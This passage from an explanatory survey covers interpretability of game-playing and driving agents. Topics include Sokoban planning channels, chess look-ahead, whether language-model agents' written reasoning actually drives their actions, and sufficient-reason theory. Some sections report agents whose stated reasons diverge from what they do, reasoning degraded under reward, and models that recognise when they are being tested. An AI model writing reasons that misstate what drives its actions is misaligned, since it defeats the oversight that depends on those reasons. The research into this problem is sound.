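$$w_k \cdot (g + w_k) = l_k + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

The arithmetic guarantees the higher score, so the evidence has to come from whether the agent now acts as if $k$ were true. In Seaquest, the researcher would push the activations towards "not low" while the on-screen gauge still showed 12 units, then check whether the submarine still went up. Researchers also set activations to zero (ablation) or replace them with activations from a different input (activation patching).

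Redrawing the oxygen gauge on the screen would also test whether oxygen affects the agent's action. But some causes of an action, such as a plan, are not on the screen, and testing them requires a change inside the network.

### A plan drawn in arrows

The most thorough work of this kind is on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses levels of 8 by 8 squares with four boxes and four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. Whether a move is good often depends on what the player will do many steps later.

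Their agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers has a memory that lasts from one step to the next and is laid out like the board, with 32 activations per square. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The network has no built-in model of the game or procedure for trying out moves in advance, yet DRC agents behave as if they planned, and they play better when given extra time to compute.

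Bush and colleagues guessed which concepts a planner would need and trained probes for two of them. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either probe can also predict "never". The correct labels depend on how the rest of the game goes, so an accurate probe has extracted information about the agent's future behaviour.

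Each probe received only the 32 activations at one square, so with five labels it had 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself, and adding the activations of the surrounding squares hardly helped. The network therefore stores what it will do at a square in the activations for that square. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, most formed connected paths from boxes to targets, often with a flaw such as a missing arrow.

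The arrows also showed how plans develop. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one. To measure how plans develop, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 games. Over those 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate, so the plan was improving even while the agent stood still.

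### Steering the agent onto a longer route

The arrows could still be a by-product while another process chooses the moves. Bush and colleagues tested this in levels with a short and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short one. At squares on the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activations. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads into it. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with untrained probes, whose weights were random.

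| Route changed | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | trained | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own path | random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Path of a box | trained | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Path of a box | random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Each figure covers 200 levels and is averaged over five probes. Random weights sometimes worked too, and their success varied greatly between probes, so a single striking example of steering would be weak evidence. But the difference between trained and random weights is clear, especially in the last layer.

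These results show that the plan faithfully explains many of the agent's moves. If someone says the agent stepped left to get behind a box and push it up, a researcher can erase the planned push and see whether the agent still steps left. The plan also covers delayed consequences, which a map of the current frame can't show, but it doesn't explain why the network formed that plan.

### How the plan grows

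In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism that builds the plan in another DRC agent. Each layer of the agent's memory has 32 channels, and each channel is a map of the board with one activation per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and could read much of the plan without a probe.

| Channels | What they mark | Number |
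|---|---|---|
| Box movement | squares from which a box will move in one particular direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction | 10 |
| Combined paths | planned moves in several directions | 29 |
| Next action | the agent's very next move | 8 |
| Objects | mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | no pattern that the researchers could recognise | 21 |

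The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the agent's solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the long-term plan.

The network builds paths with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. Some kernels mark the first squares next to boxes and targets, and others extend these marks. For a channel that marks pushes to the right, a simplified version of the extension rule is:

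$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = p(x) + a\,p(x-1) + b\,p(x+1)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the activation at square $x$, counted from the left, and $a$ and $b$ are positive. The term with $a$ continues a path forwards from a box, and the term with $b$ continues one backwards from a target. If a box is on square 1 and its target on square 6, the two ends meet after two rounds:

| Round | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
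|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | → |
| 1 | → | → | | → | → |
| 2 | → | → | → | → | → |

Kernels between channels for different directions let a path turn. They are weaker than the kernels for going straight, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue ahead.

The same rule removes dead ends. A wall produces a negative activation. If the wall is at $x+1$, the term $b\,p(x+1)$ lowers the activation at $x$, which then lowers the one before it, and so on back along the path. In one large level, the path from the target went straight at a junction, turned, and ran into a wall. Negative values spread back to the junction, and another branch grew from there and joined the path from the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

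Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this intervention on fading paths in 512 levels. It kept the neighbouring part of the path from disappearing in 85.1% of cases in channels for moves more than about ten steps ahead, but in only 48.9% in channels for nearer moves. They point out that negative values in the channels for nearer moves also have other functions, such as settling conflicts between paths. If two paths leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and soon only the slightly stronger one remains. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this suppression, both paths stayed in the plan.

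### Why the agent takes the shorter path

The agent loses 0.1 points with every step, and it usually pushes a box along the shortest path. All paths grow at about the same speed, so a shorter path normally connects first and suppresses a longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels represent length for the agent to compare.

To test this, they gave the network two unfinished plans, one for a path of 13 squares and one for a path of 7, each with two squares missing. The agent took the longer path, whose signal was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer path had three squares missing and the shorter one two, the agent took the shorter path. The explanation "it went this way because it was shorter" would therefore predict normal play well but be wrong about the cause. The mistake would be hard to detect by watching the agent, because in normal play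 the shorter path is nearly always the one that connects first.

Some true reasons for an agent's decisions have nothing to do with the puzzle. When a box had two equally good routes, down then right or right then down, the agent chose down first because the "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more than the "right" channels. This explanation is faithful and unambiguous, but a player who asked for a reason would probably find it disappointing.

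### How much of the network the account covers

Several tests support the account. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the agent's next move by editing channels according to their labels, and measured how often this worked over 10,000 moves. Editing the best next-action channels worked 99.7% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which partly explains their low rate. Edits based on probes worked 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. The researchers concluded that the probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

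The account also led to a way to help the agent solve larger levels. The network had trained on levels of 10 by 10 squares, and its plans faded over longer distances. It failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15. If the extension kernels build the plan, strengthening them should make the plan reach further. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. Larger factors could make the plan chaotic.

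However, 21 channels have no label, and some labels are loose. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reconstruct each channel's activations from object positions and future moves. The correlation was 66.4% for box channels and 48.0% for combined-path channels, compared with 40.2% for channels without a label. They regard these figures as lower bounds because the method was simple, but the largest group of path channels scored only slightly higher than the unlabelled ones. They also can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving it by a single square sometimes changes which plan it follows.

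The short account also leaves out part of the computation. One move requires about 100 million multiplications in the three layers, which would take a person more than 30 years at ten seconds each. A person can follow how paths grow on a board in minutes, but only with a simplified version of the computation that sometimes predicts the wrong move. The main features seem stable, since four other agents of the same design, trained separately, also developed path channels, extension kernels and competition between paths.

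### Cheese or corner

A real mechanism may be only one of several that drive the same behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network of 3.5 million weights that steers an agent through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner, so the agent's behaviour didn't show whether it was heading for the cheese or the corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Using three distances in the maze to predict whether it would reach the cheese gave the right answer in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

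Of the 128 channels about halfway through the network, 11 visibly track the cheese. To test their role, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from other mazes. The agent's preferred action at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

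The researchers could often send the agent to a chosen spot by raising one of the 32,768 activations in this part of the network. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found. They also recorded how the presence of cheese changed the activations. Subtracting this change made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect, which the idea of a simple "cheese signal" doesn't explain.

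### A winning move that the network finds and doesn't play

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, provides a test on a larger network that people built to win rather than to study. The engine normally searches through many continuations, but its policy network can also play without search, giving each legal move a probability in a single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated whether this network's internal computation takes later moves into account. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights. They used about 22,500 puzzles, each with a single best line of play, that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't.

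The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes patching possible. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that mattered to the network but hardly affected the weaker version. They then copied the activations of one square from the altered board into the run on the original. Patching the destination square of the player's second move had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it was equivalent on average to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, would have lowered it only to about 37%.

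Two further results are consistent with this. A probe identified the destination of the following move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. One attention weight, out of about 1.5 million, often carries information from that square back to the destination of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this weight to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

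Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker traces of later moves, up to the player's fourth. When two first moves were about equally good, disturbing the continuation of one often made the network favour the other, so it apparently considers more than one line. The mechanism depends on the type of position, however, because the part of the network that contains Jenner and colleagues' attention weight matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less in other puzzles. Probes could also read the opponent's replies, although patching them had no clear direct effect. Cruz concluded that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

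Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then showed that the network can find the right move through look-ahead and still play a different one. To see which move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer, they passed the activations after that layer through the network's output stage. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first after a middle or late layer, but the network's final choice was another move. They collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under similar selection rules.

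The network looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles too. Patching gave the same pattern, and probes could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Most of the winning moves were checks or captures, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safe positions. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, though the network also failed 129 puzzles it had solved without steering.

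A researcher who had found the look-ahead mechanism and seen it active in one of these positions would have wrongly predicted the sacrifice. An explanation of a particular decision must include whatever competes with the mechanism, not just evidence that the mechanism exists or affects the probability of a move. Sandmann and colleagues identified the competitor as a preference for safety, but they can't say exactly how the network computes it.

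### From single games to larger agents

These studies show that the reasons for an agent's decisions can be read from an ordinary network, but under favourable conditions. Sokoban is hard because moves have delayed consequences, but it has few objects, no chance events and nothing hidden, and the agent chooses among a handful of moves. Bush and colleagues could use the game's rules to decide which concepts to look for and its grid to decide where to look. Someone studying a driving agent this way would have to guess which concepts it represents before training any probes. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but left open whether agents in general learn to plan.

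The work also took experts a long time. Taufeeque and colleagues examined every channel by hand, but their account still has gaps. For the much larger chess network, three studies have found parts of a look-ahead mechanism, but none describes step by step how the network chooses a move.

Much of the recent work on larger systems concerns language models, some of which now learn partly by reinforcement learning and act as agents. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, methods that had succeeded on artificially simple models failed on real ones in 2024 and 2025. More encouraging results came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Using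 newer AI tools, he now estimates from a sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. For a larger model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates roughly 90%, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

Even if these estimates hold up, they mainly improve decomposability by naming the parts, but a decision depends on how the parts work together. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised this objection in the Hindustan Times report, arguing that a neuron with a harmless meaning could play a role in a harmful plan when it fires together with others. The path channels in Sokoban show the difference between naming parts and explaining a decision. Labelling the channels showed what the agent planned to do, but researchers had to study the kernels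 as well to discover that the agent doesn't choose a path based on how short it is.

At least one research team has turned to a more pragmatic approach. Its talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recommends tasks that test whether researchers' methods help with safety problems in current models. One case study that influenced the team was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in the language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A partial account can be enough to change what a network does. For example, Sandmann and colleagues got the chess network to solve most of the forgotten puzzles without knowing exactly how it computes its preference for safety.

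## Do an agent's written reasons match what it does?

Experts needed much work to read a plan out of a Sokoban network, and the result still had gaps. Agents built on language models seem to make that work unnecessary because they write down their reasons before they act. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) had such models play 20 Atari games, including Seaquest. At each turn, the game pauses while the model receives the current frame and some earlier ones, then writes a short thought followed by one to ten actions. When the model moves the submarine up in Seaquest, it may therefore have first written "oxygen is low".

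A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm or a path for a car. Some of these models first generate reasoning text, which researchers call a trace or chain of thought. Developers often train these models further by reinforcement learning.

Text looks like the most readable way to represent an agent's reasons. Nobody has to define predicates beforehand or draw heatmaps to interpret it. It can mention any object, relation or goal, and anyone can read it in seconds. It also has an advantage over the commentary in Lipton's example, which a second model produced to accompany the first model's actions. Here the same model writes the text and chooses the action, and the text is part of the input from which it computes that action.

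### Why fluent text can be wrong about the action

The text is only part of that input. If $o$ is what the agent observes, $z$ its text and $a$ its action, then:

$$\pi(a,z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\;\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

The agent writes the text based on the observation, then chooses the action based on both the observation and the text. The $o$ in the last term means that the observation can also affect the action directly, without going through the text. A network may learn to choose actions from the observation alone while writing sensible text that has no effect on them.

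Training on reward doesn't prevent this, because the reward depends on the action. According to *G1* (2025), which trains vision-language models on visual games, a model can describe the screen wrongly, reason wrongly and still earn reward, which reinforces the faulty text. *GTR* (2025) describes a more extreme outcome, "thought collapse", in which the text becomes unrelated to the state during training. In a household task, one agent wrote that the image offered no useful information.

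Text that describes the game incorrectly can also influence an agent's actions. Fu and colleagues observed decisions that followed outdated text from earlier turns even though the current frames contradicted it.

### Testing "oxygen is low"

Suppose a Seaquest agent writes "oxygen is low, so I should surface" and goes up. A researcher can change the text to "the tank is full, so I should stay down" and leave the picture alone. The researcher can also redraw the gauge as full and keep the original text. Three possible agents would respond differently:

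| Gauge | Text | Agent that follows its text | Agent that reads the gauge directly | Agent that flees the shark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units | low, so surface | up | up | up |
| 12 units | full, so stay down | not up | up | up |
| Full | low, so surface | up | not up | up |
| Full | full, so stay down | not up | not up | up |

Changing either the text or the gauge while keeping the other fixed shows whether an agent follows its text or reads the gauge directly. If it reads the gauge directly, its text correctly gives the reason for the move, even though the text didn't influence the move.

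Even if an agent acts on what it writes, its stated reason may be wrong. For example, it may write "oxygen is low" whenever a shark comes close. The text then causes the move, but oxygen isn't the reason. To check, a researcher can redraw the oxygen gauge as full and have the agent write a new text. If it still writes that oxygen is low, the sentence doesn't come from the gauge.

### Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness

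Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish two standards for an agent's written reasons. Researchers can check behavioural faithfulness from traces alone, by seeing whether observation, text and action fit together. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the text to contain the cause of the action, which only an intervention can establish.

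Their driving agent writes a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification for its next move ($z_2$) and a decision such as "yield, keep lane" ($z_3$). It then outputs a path for the next six seconds. In a mechanistically faithful agent with $K$ such steps, each step depends only on the one before it, and the following holds for every step $k$:

$$p\big(a \mid do(z_k = z'_k),\, o,\, z_{<k}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1:K}\sim p(\cdot\mid z'_k)}\big[\,p(a \mid z_K)\,\big]$$

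The left side is the probability of an action after a researcher replaces step $k$ with $z'_k$ and leaves the observation and earlier steps unchanged. The right side is the probability of that action if the agent writes the remaining steps from $z'_k$ and acts on the last one. The observation $o$ appears only on the left, so it must not lead the agent back to its original choice. For example, if someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the planned path must turn right.

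Taken literally, the equation is too strict for driving. "Turn right" doesn't specify how sharply the road bends, so an agent that chose its path from those words alone would soon leave the road. Any useful driving agent will violate the equation to some degree, and in practice it matters how much the agent's choice depends on the text.

Foutter and colleagues consider the condition generally impractical to train for directly, so they check five pairs for consistency instead: picture and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. If $R(u,v)$ is 1 for a consistent pair and 0 otherwise, the trace as a whole scores:

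$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)\in C} R(u,v)$$

A single mismatch brings the score to 0. Foutter and colleagues argue that a mechanistically faithful agent must always score 1 if the judgements of consistency are perfect. Their proof assumes that when one step causes the next, the two agree in meaning. An agent that turned right whenever it wrote "turn left" could satisfy the equation but fail the check. They acknowledge that a score of 1 doesn't prove faithfulness either, since an agent can write consistent text but compute its action in another way.

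### Rewarding text that fits

Before training their own agent, Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model, on 200 scenes. Reinforcement learning had often improved the planned path even where the written reasons stayed the same or got worse, so they decided to reward the reasons as well.

They trained a critic, Pinocchio, to estimate the probability $c(u,v)$ that a pair is consistent. The driving agent then learns to maximise:

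$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\mathrm{ADE}(a,a^{*}) + \sum_{(u,v)\in C}\lambda_{u,v}\,\log c(u,v)\Big]$$

ADE is the average distance between the planned path $a$ and the path $a^{*}$ that an expert driver took, and $\lambda_{u,v}$ is the weight of each pair. The critic learned from 40,000 traces labelled by the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these traces contained planted contradictions. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority label from human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair.

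The agents trained on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States. The results below come from about 20,000 scenes in Germany.

| What training rewarded | Path error | All five pairs consistent | Justification fits path |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Path only | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Path, and reasoning like the expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
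| Path, and Pinocchio's verdicts | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio made the traces more consistent but slightly reduced accuracy, and nearly four in ten traces still contained a mismatch. Gemini also judged the final traces, so part of the improvement may be a better fit to how Gemini rates consistency.

In a further test, the researchers used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The agent trained with Pinocchio responded to the hazard in its text in 18.2% of scenes and in its path in 31.8%. It did both and attributed the manoeuvre to the hazard in only 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, so the difference could easily be chance. In one scene, an agent trained on path error alone wrote that it should slow down and then sped up.

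None of these results comes from overwriting the trained agent's text, so they are evidence of behavioural faithfulness only.

### Text that agrees without mattering

A model can show one kind of faithfulness and none of the other. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared what driving models wrote with how they drove in a simulator, then replaced the text. One model, ORION, looked excellent at first, because its stated intention matched its driving 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement was as low as 13%, partly because the text still called for braking after the car had slowed to a crawl.

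Replacing the text reversed the ranking. When the researchers took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road, the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds fell by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order reduced it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated reduced it by 0.85 metres. The text affects ORION's driving, but not through its meaning, and the two agree because both depend on the same picture.

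Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made it cover 20 metres less in about six seconds, while text about accelerating lengthened its planned path. When the researchers inserted "road is clear" although there was an obstacle, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials but still stopped for a car blocking the lane. Its actions therefore depend on both the text and the image, and the text has less influence when the obstacle is more prominent. The simulator's images differ from the real footage Alpamayo trained on, which probably exaggerates the influence of the text.

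How much the text influences an agent's actions also depends on what other information the agent has. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases and the opposite way in 14.9%. In the rest it hardly moved, perhaps sometimes because the arm had not yet reached the object. Over 100 trials, the robot succeeded in 86% with its own text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. Yet Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that the text had a large effect on the same model when the instruction named the wrong object. The reasoning text was then the only remaining source of the right goal, and a correct text recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success.

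### When the decision takes shape

If an agent chooses an action before it writes anything, its text can only justify that action afterwards. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) looked for the point at which an assistant following a group conversation decides whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice at about 13% of decision points. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, can answer directly or reason first. Without reasoning, it speaks almost every time.

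Probes trained to detect the model's decision scored 0.664 before the reasoning began, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was hardly better than the 0.631 of a simple classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The probes' score stayed near that level through three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. In a version of the model trained to answer directly, probes scored 0.997 before it produced any output. The reasoning model therefore seems to decide while it writes, although the last probe may partly be detecting a conclusion already in the text. In longer conversations, some sign of the decision was present before the reasoning.

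Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied another model, which had to fetch a key and reach a goal in a small grid, and found that it decided earlier in its reasoning. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the text. Where the text explicitly stated a choice, the preference had usually settled about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. The last few sentences, where a reader might look for the reason, were therefore often written after the choice.

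Mendi and Bent also altered the reasoning to test whether it causes the decision. Keeping only the first half changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, which is what the model does when it doesn't reason at all, so much of the effect came from disrupting the reasoning format rather than from losing content. The first half preserved 12.6 percentage points more decisions than filler did, and this difference is better evidence that content matters than either total.

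They then tried to strengthen the link by rewarding it:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,\mathrm{dep})$$

Here dep is 1 if finishing the reasoning leads to a different decision than cutting it short, so a correct decision can earn 1.3 instead of 1. The table gives the advantage, in percentage points, of real text over filler after each of three training runs.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
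|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| Correct decisions and dependence | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

No run scored higher than the untrained model's 12.6 points, and the runs varied too much to show a difference between the two rewards. Mendi and Bent suggest that a model can earn the bonus by depending on whether a reasoning text is present, regardless of what it contains.

### Acting on the conclusion

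Even when the content matters, an agent may act on the plan it states but not on the reason it gives for that plan. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran a test similar to the Seaquest one. Their agent has to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. They built 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and had Qwen3-8B write its reasoning for each.

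This agent's actions followed its written reasoning. With its own reasoning, it moved the file in 45 of the unlocked versions and in none of the locked ones. When given the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. With the reasoning held fixed, there were at most two pairs in which changing the history affected whether it moved the file.

However, when Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock and left the rest of the reasoning unchanged, the move changed in just one pair. The agent apparently acted on the conclusions and plan later in the text. Similarly, if someone changed "oxygen is low" to "the tank is full" in a Seaquest agent's reasoning but left "so I should surface", the submarine might still surface. That would not prove oxygen irrelevant, because the original sentence may have led the agent to its conclusion.

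The equation of Foutter and colleagues avoids this problem because the agent rewrites every later step after the change. For Seaquest, the researcher would change the sentence about oxygen, delete the text after it, and let the agent continue. If the agent then writes that it should stay down, and does, the sentence about oxygen contributed to the original decision. If it gives another reason for surfacing and still surfaces, the decision didn't depend on that sentence.

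## Can several different explanations of one decision all be correct?

Sometimes two explanations of the same action are both true. Suppose a submarine follows one rule, which is to go up if oxygen is low or all six divers are aboard. This is much like the first of the non-overlapping rules that Emunds and colleagues use in NEXUS. The submarine's oxygen is nearly gone, the sixth diver has just climbed in, and it goes up. Low oxygen and a full load are both correct explanations, because either alone would have made it go up.

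### What makes a reason sufficient

A set of facts $S$ about a state $s$ is a sufficient reason for the action if every state that shares those facts leads to the same action:

$$\pi(s') = \pi(s) \quad \text{for every state } s' \text{ that agrees with } s \text{ on } S$$

A sufficient reason is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), in which small language models search for such reasons with at most 30 queries, notes that one decision may have several minimal sufficient reasons of different sizes.

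Suppose three facts describe the submarine's state: oxygen is low, six divers are aboard, and a shark is close. They form eight possible sets, counting the empty one. Six of these are sufficient because they include the fact about oxygen or the one about divers, but only the two sets that contain just one of those facts and nothing else are minimal.

Software that looks for a minimal reason usually returns just one. The method in *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking* (2026) starts with all the facts, tries to drop each in turn, and keeps a fact only if the decision could change without it. If it tests the oxygen fact first, it drops that fact, because the divers still guarantee the action, and it returns "six divers are aboard". If it tests the divers first, it returns "oxygen is low". The order in which the method tests the facts determines which explanation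 the user sees, and the output doesn't show that there was another.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, therefore allow the word "because" only if a decision has a single sufficient reason. In their example, a college admits Greg, who passed the entrance exam, has applied before and has work experience. Passing the exam together with either of the other two facts would have been enough, so the decision has two sufficient reasons. Passing the exam was necessary, since it belongs to both, but under their rule we can't say that Greg got in because of his work experience. The submarine's two reasons have no fact in common, so neither fact was necessary.

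### How hard it is to find the smallest reason

An obvious way to choose between reasons is to take the shortest. Suppose an agent goes up if its score reaches 5, and low oxygen adds 5 points, a full load 3 and a close shark 2. If all three hold, low oxygen alone is a sufficient reason, and so are the full load and the close shark together. Low oxygen is the shortest reason. But under the surfacing rule, the two reasons are equally short, so length can't decide between them.

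Finding the shortest reason can also be very hard. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared models that take true-or-false inputs and give a yes-or-no answer:

| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
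| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* facts? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most *k* facts change the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |

"Polynomial" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial method that always finds one.

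In a linear model, a computer can rank the facts by how strongly they support the decision and keep the top *k*. If those aren't sufficient, no other *k* facts are. In a decision tree, the answers along one path always form a sufficient reason, though some may be unnecessary. It is easy to check whether a reason is sufficient in a tree, but finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete.

Even checking a proposed reason for a neural network's decision is hard. A single counterexample refutes the reason, but confirming it may require ruling out a counterexample in every combination of the remaining facts. Twenty true-or-false facts have 1,048,576 combinations. If each of the 180 numbers in JAXAtari's Seaquest state were only true or false, there would be about 10⁵⁴. Finding the smallest reason also requires searching over sets of facts, and most theorists believe that problems of this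 type are harder than NP-complete ones.

These results describe the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues also don't present complexity as the definitive measure of interpretability, since most definitions of interpretability depend on people.

The definition of a sufficient reason also covers states the game may never produce. Excluding these states would make it easier to check whether a reason is sufficient, but false explanations could then pass. If a shark came close only when oxygen was low, "a shark is close" would be a sufficient reason for surfacing in every state the game could reach, even though sharks aren't part of the rule.

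### Taxis that drive alike

Unlike in the cases so far, someone who knows only what an agent does, and not the rule it follows, may find that several policies fit. The simplest case is a tie between strategies. *Complexity scaling and optimal policy degeneracy in quantum reinforcement learning* (2026) found settings in a quantum-control problem where two qualitatively different strategies earn exactly the same return. In those settings, a higher return can't explain why the agent chose one strategy over the other.

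The Rashomon effect, which Leo Breiman described in 2001, occurs when models perform equally well but rely on different inputs. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for policies that behave identically, not just equally well. Their agent drives a taxi that has to complete five jobs before it runs out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy and trained 100 networks to imitate it, varying only the random seed. They calculated every state each network could reach, with its probabilities, instead of sampling games. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

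The researchers ranked the ten inputs by how strongly each network's output responded to small changes in them. Apparently only 21 of the 82 networks had exactly the same ranking as another network. Fuel ranked second for some networks, and the taxi's horizontal position ranked second for others. These differences are weak evidence that the networks had different reasons, because the top-ranked input for all 21 was a marker for whether the task is over, which can hardly guide a taxi that is still driving.

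A second experiment is more convincing. Gross and colleagues took five networks that behaved identically and gave them more jobs. The table shows how likely each network was to finish.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

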